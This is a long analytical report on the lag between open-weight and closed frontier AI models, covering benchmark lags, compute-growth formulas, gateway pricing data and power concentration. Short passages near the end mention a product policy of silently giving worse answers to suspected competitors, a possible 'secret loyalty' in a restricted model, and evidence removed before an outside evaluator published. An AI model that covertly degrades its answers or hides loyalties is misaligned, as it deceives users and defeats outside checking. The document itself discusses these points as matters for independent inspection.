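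So far, leaders have not been able to keep a major advance to themselves for long. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three periods, marked by larger models, then reasoning, then agents that carry out long tasks. In each period, a closed developer jumped ahead and others worked out how. Open models took about half as long to catch up in each period as in the one before.

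This pattern is encouraging for followers, but it rests on only three cases, and the researchers used different tests for each. They measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of the period. By then the leaders had usually released better models, so faster catching up does not necessarily mean a smaller lag.

### How far behind followers are

Most direct measurements compare the best open-weight model with earlier closed ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability and published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also lists a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of partly built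 IKEA furniture.

| Source and date | What was compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

For the October 2025 figure, Epoch AI tracked the best closed and open scores over time and measured how much later open models reached each level. It counted an open model as having caught up if the remaining difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126 and so counted as equal, about 14 months after GPT-4 appeared. At another point, the lag disappeared when Meta's Llama 3.1 scored as well as the best closed model of mid-2024. The average therefore combines lags of very different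 lengths, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

In May 2026, Epoch AI used a different method. For each day since January 1, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright. Because the method changed, and four months lies well inside the earlier interval, the difference from the earlier result is poor evidence that followers fell further behind.

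#### Hacking ability

AISI found that the lag depended on the kind of hacking. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI put less weight on this result because it had fewer such networks to test on. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up.

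Much of the reason Epoch AI's October figure shows a longer lag than AISI's may be how each organization counts. AISI counts from the closed model's release to the open one's. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with what closed models could do six to seven months before October. But GLM-5.3 was already available by August 21, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it. Its hacking score of 160 was higher than that of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on March 5. Counted from release to release, the lag behind GPT-5.4 was therefore at most five and a half months.

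A follower can also acquire a dangerous ability before it matches the leader overall. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Claude Mythos Preview a hacking score of 165, five points above GLM-5.3, but caution that some scores are based on only a few tests. Yet Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, which develops GLM-5.3, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

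#### Private tests

Open models lag further behind the leading models on tests whose questions are private. Across 17 tests in mid-2026, the lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. A likely reason, which Epoch AI also gives, is that open developers tune their models more aggressively for public tests. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index also widened after the index moved to mostly private questions.

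Some of the difference may come from how the tests are run. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and a faulty setup there can lower a model's score. But private tests may also overstate open models' abilities, because developers can train them on similar tasks without seeing the exact questions. Closed developers have more business customers and learn more from how those customers use their models, so the lag in everyday work could be longer than the lag on any of these tests.

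It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. On the same 17 tests, it was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Mozilla's analysis suggests it is shrinking, since the length of tasks that open models could complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up within a year, but Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and trends this short often change when the next model comes out.

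### What a lag in months leaves out

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but leading developers may have better models they haven't released. For example, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems.

The real lag is the time between the leader's release and the follower's, plus any time the leader held its model back, minus any time the follower did. Suppose an open model matches a closed one four months after the closed model's release, and the leader had used its model privately for three months before that. The real lag was seven months if the follower released its model as soon as it was ready, and six if it waited a month. Outsiders seldom know either delay, so they can't tell how much to adjust the published figures.

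A steady lag can also hide a growing difference in ability, as in the earlier example of a leader that doubled its speed. Mozilla's figures allow a rough estimate for current models. If the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months and open models lag by 4.4 months, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 3.

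Epoch AI's general index showed no such change up to May 2026. Epoch's first study found a lag of 3.5 months and a gap of 7 points, and its second found a lag of 4 months and a gap of 8 points. Both work out to about two points a month.

More recent evidence suggests that progress has since sped up, at least at OpenAI. In November 2026 the company published its records of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Using these records, METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If every ability had improved that much faster, a four-month lag would now represent as much progress as 28 months did before. The true figure could be far lower, since loss on code is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

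## Why shared methods also help the leader

The leader can read a published method too. If the method doubles what everyone gets out of a chip, the ratio between the leader's effective compute and a follower's stays the same.

### Cheaper training for everyone

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown examined what happens as training gets cheaper. Costs fall because chips do more computation per dollar and because better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Training a program to label the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

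When training gets cheaper, more developers can afford a model of any given ability (the access effect), and each developer gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a large company, a firm with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some new ability. As costs fall, the large company becomes able to do so first, then the firm, and finally the individual, but by then the company's models can do much more.

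Every particular ability therefore spreads, while the biggest spender stays ahead. If people fear that only one company will be able to find certain software flaws, the access effect eventually ends that monopoly, but it does not help with the fear that one company will always have the best model.

The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same improvements and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. But the largest developers have increased their spending fastest. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. OpenAI also described GPT-2's design in detail but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's. Rising spending and greater secrecy both favor the leader. Open weights and distillation help followers by letting them skip some of the training.

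### What remains when everyone has the same methods

Bostrom argued that if algorithms were shared, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data. Money buys computing power, and governments can control it to some extent, so he concluded that influence over advanced AI would roughly follow existing wealth and power. Openness could therefore protect the world from an unknown laboratory with a lucky discovery and still leave today's richest companies and states in charge.

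Bostrom described an exception in which there is already enough hardware for very powerful AI and only one idea is missing. If all research were secret, each group would have to make every earlier discovery itself, which would strongly favor large teams. If the earlier discoveries were public, a small group would need only the last one, so openness would make it more likely that a small group ends up in control.

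So far, computing power seems to have mattered more than any single idea. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025. They used each model's training compute, release date and developer to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For the highest-scoring models, computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance. The top model at the end of the period had used about 5,000 times as much computing power as the top model at the start. Over the same period, methods that spread through the field improved performance as much as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power would have.

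The study left out reasoning models, and its figures for large closed models are estimates by outsiders. But computing power remained the main factor when the researchers excluded those estimates.

### From a hardware advantage to a lag

A simple model shows how long such an advantage lasts. Assume that a model's ability depends only on the effective compute used to train it. The leader has R times as much as the follower, and both multiply theirs by g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level when its own effective compute has grown R-fold. That takes as many years as it takes for repeated multiplication by g to reach R, so

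lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's computing power and effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If they share every method, the follower lags by ln(10)/ln(12) years, or about 11 months. If the leader also has private methods that make it three times as efficient, it has 30 times the follower's effective compute, and the lag rises to about 16 months. Publishing those methods would cut the lag by about five months, but the 11 months due to the leader's greater computing power would remain.

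Publication shortens the follower's lag by the same five months whatever the difference in hardware, so sharing matters most between developers with similar resources. If the leader had only twice the follower's chips, publication would cut the lag from about 9 months to 3. If it had a hundred times as many, the lag would fall from about 28 months to 22.

Twelvefold growth is close to current estimates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithms have become two to six times as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of 10 to 30 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses tenfold growth and calls this conservative.

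| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag if all methods are shared | Lag if the leader is privately three times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 12 months | 18 months |
| 12 times | 11 months | 16 months |
| 30 times | 8 months | 12 months |

The figure for algorithms is less certain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

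A private threefold advantage is also plausible. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing power as others to reach the same score. Even within one company, some models were more than 40 times as efficient as others. But these differences mostly helped developers make good small models and did much less to put anyone ahead at the frontier.

Most measured lags are 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 11 months in the example, even though many followers have less than a tenth of the leader's hardware. Distillation could explain much of the difference, since the lag would fall to about 6 months if the follower alone became three times as efficient. Leaders also use many of their chips to serve customers, and the measured lags exclude the time leaders keep their models private. The 11-month figure is best read as the lag for a follower that can read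 every paper but has no better model to learn from.

### Methods that need a lot of hardware

Some methods help much more in large training runs, so the leader gains more from them even after publishing them. The formula leaves out this difference because it applies the same factor to everyone.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call such methods compute-dependent. They used published results to estimate how much each method reduces the computing power a developer needs for the same performance. Among compute-dependent methods, the estimated reduction was 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold for dividing a model into experts. Methods that work at any size gave smaller gains, such as 1.7-fold for a better way of representing word order.

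They also trained small language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, in which the model relates each word to only some of the earlier ones, made the smaller model about half as efficient as the ordinary version but did almost no harm to the larger one. This fits their theory, but the test was weak because the two sizes were close together and neither of the compute-dependent methods they tried improved efficiency in either model.

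*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, provides better evidence. Earlier researchers had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements from that period on small models, the total gain was less than tenfold. They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at several sizes. The Transformer was 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one, and the advantage kept growing with scale.

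Extending these trends to the largest training runs of 2023 gave a total gain of about 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run: the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For very small training runs, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade. The extrapolation is long, since the largest model trained had 29 million parameters. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the key difference between the designs by 25% either way.

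This can lengthen the lag even when nobody keeps secrets. In the extreme case, all progress in algorithms comes from methods that help only with more hardware. A follower then can't match the leader's model until it has as much computing power as the leader used. If computing power grows fivefold a year, closing a tenfold gap takes ln(10)/ln(5) years, or about 17 months instead of 11.

The largest followers can still use many of these scale-dependent methods. DeepSeek trained V3, a model divided into experts, in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on better chips to train a Llama model that performed no better. Universities and small firms are at a greater disadvantage because they may never have enough chips to benefit from such methods.

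Some valuable methods are hard to discover with few chips because they can look useless in small experiments. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) argues that this gives well-equipped laboratories an advantage in research as well as training. The researcher Tom Davidson objected that scientists can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replied that what leading laboratories now call a small experiment may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than an independent researcher can get. If Josephson is right, a paper describing such a method is especially valuable to a follower with enough hardware to use the method but not enough to have searched for it.

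Current methods may also favor large scale because of what developers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have developed methods suited to large training runs because they were already making their runs larger. Researchers who expected to have few chips might have found other methods, and sharing those would help small developers more.

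### The Meek Models argument

Even a permanent hardware advantage might matter less over time if extra computing power brings ever smaller improvements. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that models trained on modest budgets will eventually perform almost as well as the best.

They start from the usual relationship between computing power and pretraining loss:

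loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute. The first term is the error that training can reduce, and the 1.7 is the error that no amount of training removes. Each tenfold increase in C cuts the first term by 30%, so if it starts at 1, it falls to 0.70, then 0.49, then 0.34. If a follower always has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, its error is first 0.30 higher than the leader's, then 0.21, then 0.15.

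A follower's loss can converge with the leader's even if the leader's hardware advantage keeps growing. In the paper's main example, the follower spends $1,000 on every training run while the leader multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, so the follower's effective compute grows about 4-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. The difference in loss between their models increases for a little over three years and then shrinks toward zero.

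Meanwhile, the lag keeps growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses similar growth rates to calculate that a developer on a fixed budget advances at about 55% of the leader's speed. After ten years it would be four and a half years behind. The losses converge only because that extra progress makes so little difference to how well a model predicts text.

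The evidence in 2025 was mixed. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens were approaching the best models on MMLU-Pro. But when Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared models by number of parameters, a rough guide to training cost, the gap seemed steady or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

Their argument also depends on progress spreading between developers. A developer on a fixed budget improves only because chips and algorithms improve, and in the model it gets every improvement immediately. Fogelson and colleagues point out that secrecy could greatly slow the spread. If some progress were shared, convergence would still happen eventually, but more slowly.

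### Similar scores, unequal power

Whether models converge also depends on what is measured. Fogelson and colleagues proved that scores with an upper limit always converge under these assumptions, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without a limit generally converges only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. That double logarithm rises by less than 0.7 even when computing power goes from 10^25 to 10^50 operations.

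The gap between two models can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose the follower's model gets 99.9% of individual steps right and the leader's gets 99.99%. They look equal on a test of single steps. On a task of 1,000 steps where any mistake ruins the result, the follower's model succeeds 37% of the time and the leader's 90%. A programmer who checks the work after each step would hardly notice the difference, but a company that wants to hand a model a month's work would notice it.

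Small differences matter even more in contests, because the result depends on the opponent. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so an expensive chess computer has almost no advantage over the phone when playing humans, but it still has an advantage when playing the phone itself. In a common model of such games, a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. If strength grew with the square root of computing power, for example, a program with ten times its opponent's computing power would win 76% of its games, however good both programs became.

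Pilz and colleagues give the examples of stock trading and lawsuits, where a slightly faster trader or a slightly better argument can win everything. The same is true of hacking and political strategy in Forethought's coup scenarios. A follower whose model scores 97% on a hacking test may still lose to a leader whose model scores 99%, if the leader's model finds the decisive flaw first.

In some contests, having the better model matters less. Once a defender can find and repair every serious flaw in a system, an attacker with a better model gains nothing. An opposition party may need only competent legal advice to challenge an unlawful order, even if the government has a better adviser. The Meek Models argument is most reassuring for tasks like these, where a weaker model can be good enough.

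### What faster progress does to the forecast

Progress has sped up since researchers measured some of the trends behind these forecasts. Fogelson and colleagues illustrated their argument with METR's older estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's later update, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released from 2024 on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure, based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

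If both developers move twice as fast along the same paths, their scores on any fixed test converge in half the time. But the gap in what they can do on open-ended work grows faster. A developer with a fixed budget, moving at 55% of the leader's speed, is about 16 months behind after three years. At that point, the leader's model can handle tasks about 5 times as long as the follower's if the task length models can handle doubles every 7 months, and about 25 times as long if it doubles every 3.5 months.

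The acceleration also casts doubt on the loss equation. The equation implies that loss falls by less each year if effective compute grows steadily. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since early 2026, which suggests that new methods can postpone diminishing returns, at least for a while.

When algorithms improve faster, how far followers fall behind depends on whether they get the new methods. Suppose algorithms start improving twice as fast, while chips and spending follow the trends that Fogelson and colleagues used. If everyone shares the new methods, a developer on a fixed budget advances at 68% of the leader's speed and is 11 months behind after three years. If the leader keeps the extra progress to itself, the same developer advances at 39% of the leader's speed and is 22 months behind.

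## How rival companies, customers and universities can limit a leading company

A company close behind the leader restrains it only if someone can use the follower's model. Customers can then pay less for AI or switch away from the leader, people whom the leader might attack or outmaneuver can defend themselves, and researchers can test the leader's public claims. On July 24, 2026, Microsoft and more than 200 other organizations made versions of all these arguments in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

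### The July 2026 letter

The letter appeared eight days after Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3. Its signatories argue that open models create competition among developers and among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications, and that customers who can run a model themselves don't depend on a single supplier. They also argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that a broad community of researchers can find weaknesses in an open model and help fix them. The signatories ask American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give startups and researchers more computing power. They defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want targeted laws and contracts to deal with unlawful copying of closed models.

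Most signatories would make or save money if models became cheaper. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that run them. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave rent out computers, while Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI run open models for customers. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz invest in companies that build on AI, and software companies such as Notion and Zoom buy AI. OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models but have also released some open-weight ones, signed too, while Anthropic did not.

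These interests also affect the evidence, though they don't make the arguments wrong. Several organizations that publish figures on the use of open models signed the letter, including Vercel, Databricks, Mozilla and Lambert's newsletter Interconnects.

### Lower prices

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it, but anyone with enough chips can run most open models. Several hosting companies can therefore offer the same open model and compete until its price is little more than the cost of computing. A closed developer can then charge extra only for what its model does better. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open models can therefore hold down prices without winning much of the market.

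Prices for AI models have fallen. Mozilla reports that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, though better chips and algorithms would have lowered it even without open models. According to figures from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September (Fortune, 2026).

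Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to whichever AI model they choose. It can therefore tell whether the average price falls because sellers cut their prices or because customers move to cheaper models. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), the 13.6% fall in July came entirely from customers changing which models they used. If they had used the same mix of models as in June, the average price would have stayed about the same. Vercel values every request at the published price, so its figures miss any private discounts.

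The gateway's data also show that open models receive little of the money. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) gives the June figures, and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) gives those for August.

| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Average price of other models' tokens, compared with open ones |
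|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | About 10 times as much |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6 times as much |
| August | 56% | 14% | 8 times as much |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In July, open models accounted for 8.6% of spending and 36% of tokens, so an average open token cost 0.24 times the overall average. The other models accounted for 91.4% of spending and 64% of tokens, so their average token cost 1.43 times the overall average, six times as much as an open token. Open models' share of tokens had passed 70% by mid-October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

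Closed developers still earned more each month. Total spending on the gateway grew 37% in July, so spending on everything except the open models grew by at least a quarter, even though its share of the total fell. Anthropic's share rose from 61% to 65%, so spending on its models grew by almost half. Part of this growth came from the return of Claude Fable 5, which had been unavailable for most of June.

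Google lost far more token share than Anthropic did. Its share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1% to a quarter. Most of the share Google lost in July went to DeepSeek, especially in personal assistants, where a cheap model is often good enough. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the money.

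Cheap open models may therefore hurt a leader's weaker competitors before they hurt the leader. If they drove other closed developers out, the company with the best model might face less competition for the most demanding work. The evidence for this is slight so far. Google had gained many of its tokens in a surge in April, and it has other large businesses to pay for its research.

Open models have begun to compete for more valuable work. Their share of spending stayed below 4% from April to June, then rose in July. Vercel attributes more than 90% of that increase to Moonshot and Zhipu AI, whose newest models carry out long tasks and cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's.

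At that level the saving can be small, because Kimi K3 is much cheaper per token than the best closed models but uses many tokens. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* cites Artificial Analysis figures that put the average cost of a task at $0.94 with K3, $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 with Claude Opus 4.8. A customer who switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to K3 would save about 10% per task.

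#### How far these figures can be trusted

Other sources also show open models' share growing rapidly from a low starting point. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, another service that connects customers to many models. In mid-2025, closed models handled about 80% of its tokens and received more than 95% of the revenue. Tunguz, an investor who blogs about technology, later found that open models handled 69% of the tokens on OpenRouter. At Databricks, which sells data software to large companies, open models' share rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November, according to Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*.

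People who use these services are unusually willing to change models. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts such users because it is designed for switching between models, and it handles only about 1% of spending on running AI models. When Databricks compares open and closed models, it counts only requests to models it hosts. None of the services' data covers ChatGPT subscriptions or models that people run on their own machines. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise".

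Token counts also give a cheap summary the same weight as expensive legal work that uses the same number of tokens. Spending is the better measure of a leading company's economic power.

### The option to leave

Customers can restrain a supplier without leaving it, as long as the supplier believes they could leave. On Vercel's gateway, changing models takes one line of code. Among thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, Vercel found that three in four moved at least a tenth of their work to different models, and three in five moved at least a quarter. Using later Vercel data, Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that a model has a half-life of six weeks.

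A US government order was an accidental test of what happens when customers lose access to a leading model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, an export-control directive took effect, and Anthropic suspended access until July 1. When Fable 5 returned, total use was almost exactly the same as before. But nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it in June, so most of that use came from new customers.

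The episode shows that individual customers can easily leave a leading company, but that losing them may not hurt it much. Other customers wanted Fable 5 as long as it was the best model for some work. A competitor has to match the leader on that work before many customers can leave at once.

Open weights protect customers in a way that a second closed supplier doesn't. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using that version even if its developer raises prices, goes bankrupt or receives a government order. DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, according to Mozilla. Where the license allows it, customers can run the same weights on their own machines or have another company run them.

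#### Why customers stay

Nagle and Yue found that many customers stayed with closed models even when an open one was cheaper and scored higher. In their simulation, if all these customers moved to the better open models, average prices would fall by more than 70% and customers across the market would save an estimated $24.8 billion in 2025. Nagle and Yue suggest that the cost of switching, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models may explain why customers stay, but their data can't separate these reasons.

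Some of these customers may have been right to stay. The comparison depends on test scores, and open models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones or everyday work. Closed models also had clear advantages in Mozilla's 2026 comparison. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. In a comparison of professional work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so graders would prefer its answer about 63% of the time.

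Open models are also harder to put into use. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often. Large companies had as much trouble as small ones, which led Mozilla to blame poor tools rather than a lack of money. Developers of closed models also supply security and health-privacy certifications that some customers must have. If Mozilla is right about the tools, better hosting services would strengthen customers' bargaining position even if the models did not improve.

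### Comparable tools for defenders

The letter's argument about defense mostly concerns computer security. A company can run an open model on its own machines to search its systems for flaws, without showing its code to an AI developer. It also doesn't need the developer's permission, which matters because closed models may refuse requests that look like hacking. In a July 2026 essay on Kimi K3, Lambert uses this point to argue against banning Chinese open models in the United States. Under a ban, Americans would have closed models that limit security work, while foreign attackers could still use the open ones.

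Open models help defenders against a leading company only after a delay, because the best open models are months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Defenders can reduce the damage by fixing every flaw that older models can find, since an attacker often needs several flaws to get through a network.

A company that keeps its models closed can give defenders better tools sooner, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. But defenders can't rely on that company to protect them from itself. An open model is less capable and also available to attackers, but its developer can't withdraw it from defenders.

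### Outsiders who can check a leader's claims

The letter's signatories write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Researchers who have a model's weights can look at what happens inside it, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments. They can also be sure that the model hasn't changed between tests.

Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a policy under which Anthropic's product could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing AI. A researcher affected by such a policy might publish misleading results without knowing it. Criticism from many researchers led Anthropic to reverse the policy, but people had to know about it first.

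An open model can help outsiders judge a leading company's claims about AI in general, though its weights allow direct tests only of that model. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, most people had to take the company's word for how dangerous the model's hacking ability was. After the open model GLM-5.3 was released, anyone with enough hardware could study a similar ability directly. They could not learn from GLM-5.3 whether Mythos had a secret loyalty or how Anthropic used Mythos internally.

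To answer those questions, outsiders need access to the leader's own models and records. METR had some access at Anthropic, but the company removed much of the evidence before METR published. A competitor's open model would not have restored that evidence. Laws or contracts that protect independent inspectors would help more.

### Whether cheap models slow the leaders down

Dean Ball, who heads Strategic Futures at OpenAI, raised a different objection after the release of Kimi K3, calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress by discouraging investment. A developer earns less from being first if everyone can soon get a nearly equal model. It then has less money for the next model, and investors have less reason to provide more.

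Ball also suggested that if open models dominated, private companies might stop paying for AI development, so the state would provide AI as public infrastructure. According to The Decoder, he called this "full AI communism" and a "dystopian hellscape". The underlying concern is serious, because spreading AI could weaken several companies and leave a government as the only organization able to pay for the best models.

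The Decoder notes that OpenAI has an interest in this view because cheap open models threaten its income. But Ball personally supports open models, and OpenAI signed the July letter soon afterwards.

Lambert accepts that open models reduce leading companies' profits and will make it harder for them to raise money, but he thinks the effect is too weak to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He welcomes the effect because slower progress at the frontier would give society more time to deal with new capabilities, while cheap models would let far more businesses build AI suited to their own work. He also thinks any single company would very likely have trouble controlling such an important technology safely.

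The two men therefore agree about the mechanism but disagree about how large its effect is and whether it is good. Ball's objection partly supports the argument about concentrated power, because he accepts that open models restrain leaders. People who want advanced AI as soon as possible will see this restraint as a drawback, while those who fear a race will welcome it.

Lower profits for leaders could also hurt followers, who learn from leaders' demonstrations and distill their models. If leaders invest less, followers will have less to copy. Lambert has another reason for wanting closed models to stay a few months ahead, which is to give people time to prepare before everyone has a new capability. He concedes that open models would lose much of their value if closed ones moved too far ahead, because even a well-adapted weaker model would no longer be good enough. His position therefore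 depends on the gap staying small but not closing, which he says is hard to maintain.

So far there is little sign of the slowdown. Patience wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast, though more slowly than before. Developers have also been improving their models faster this year. But investment decisions take time to affect progress, and open models received almost none of the money spent through Vercel's gateway until July.

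### Owners of chips and clouds

When a customer moves from a closed model to an open one, the closed model's developer loses a sale, but somebody still has to run the open model. The customer often pays a cloud company to do this, and the cloud company buys chips. Spreading AI research can therefore shift power from the companies that make models to those that own the computers.

Widder, West and Whittaker made this criticism in the 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*. They argued that even the most open AI system is expensive to train and to run for many users, so openness alone does not let small organizations compete. Large companies at first fought open-source software, but later used it to set technical standards that suited them and to benefit from other people's unpaid work.

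*Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, drew on this criticism and warned that open weights could make a market look more competitive than it was if a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. One of its examples was Microsoft's decision to offer Meta's free Llama model, which competed with models from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested. A Microsoft spokesperson said that offering developers a choice would help Microsoft remain the cloud they turned to for AI. NTIA also reported a concern that cloud companies don't have to host open models and could favor their own.

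The list of signatories fits this account. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, all except Oracle signed the July letter.

Some of the criticism has held up better than the rest. Kimi K3 now competes in the market for the most advanced models, where NTIA expected open weights to have little effect. Large American companies have also lost control of open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which studied downloads of 851,000 models, found that the share belonging to American companies such as Google and Meta had fallen steeply, while Chinese and unaffiliated developers had gained. By August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Hardware ownership, however, has become more concentrated.

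Cloud companies compete with one another, and a customer can move an open model between clouds more easily than it can switch to a different closed model. A market with five large clouds and freely available models is less concentrated than one where a single company owns both the best model and the machines that run it. But if those five companies raised their prices together, more published research would not help customers much.

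### Two studies of knowledge and market power

Economists have studied what happens when knowledge spreads more slowly or when a government forces a company to share it. Two studies are especially relevant, though neither is about AI.

In *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, Akcigit and Ates (2023) tried to explain why American industries had become more concentrated since the 1980s and fewer new companies had entered them. In their mathematical model, each industry has two main companies, and each can spend money to improve its product. The one that is behind sometimes also catches up by learning what the other knows. If this happens less often, leads last longer. The leader can charge more and has less reason to improve, while the follower may stop trying because it is too far behind.

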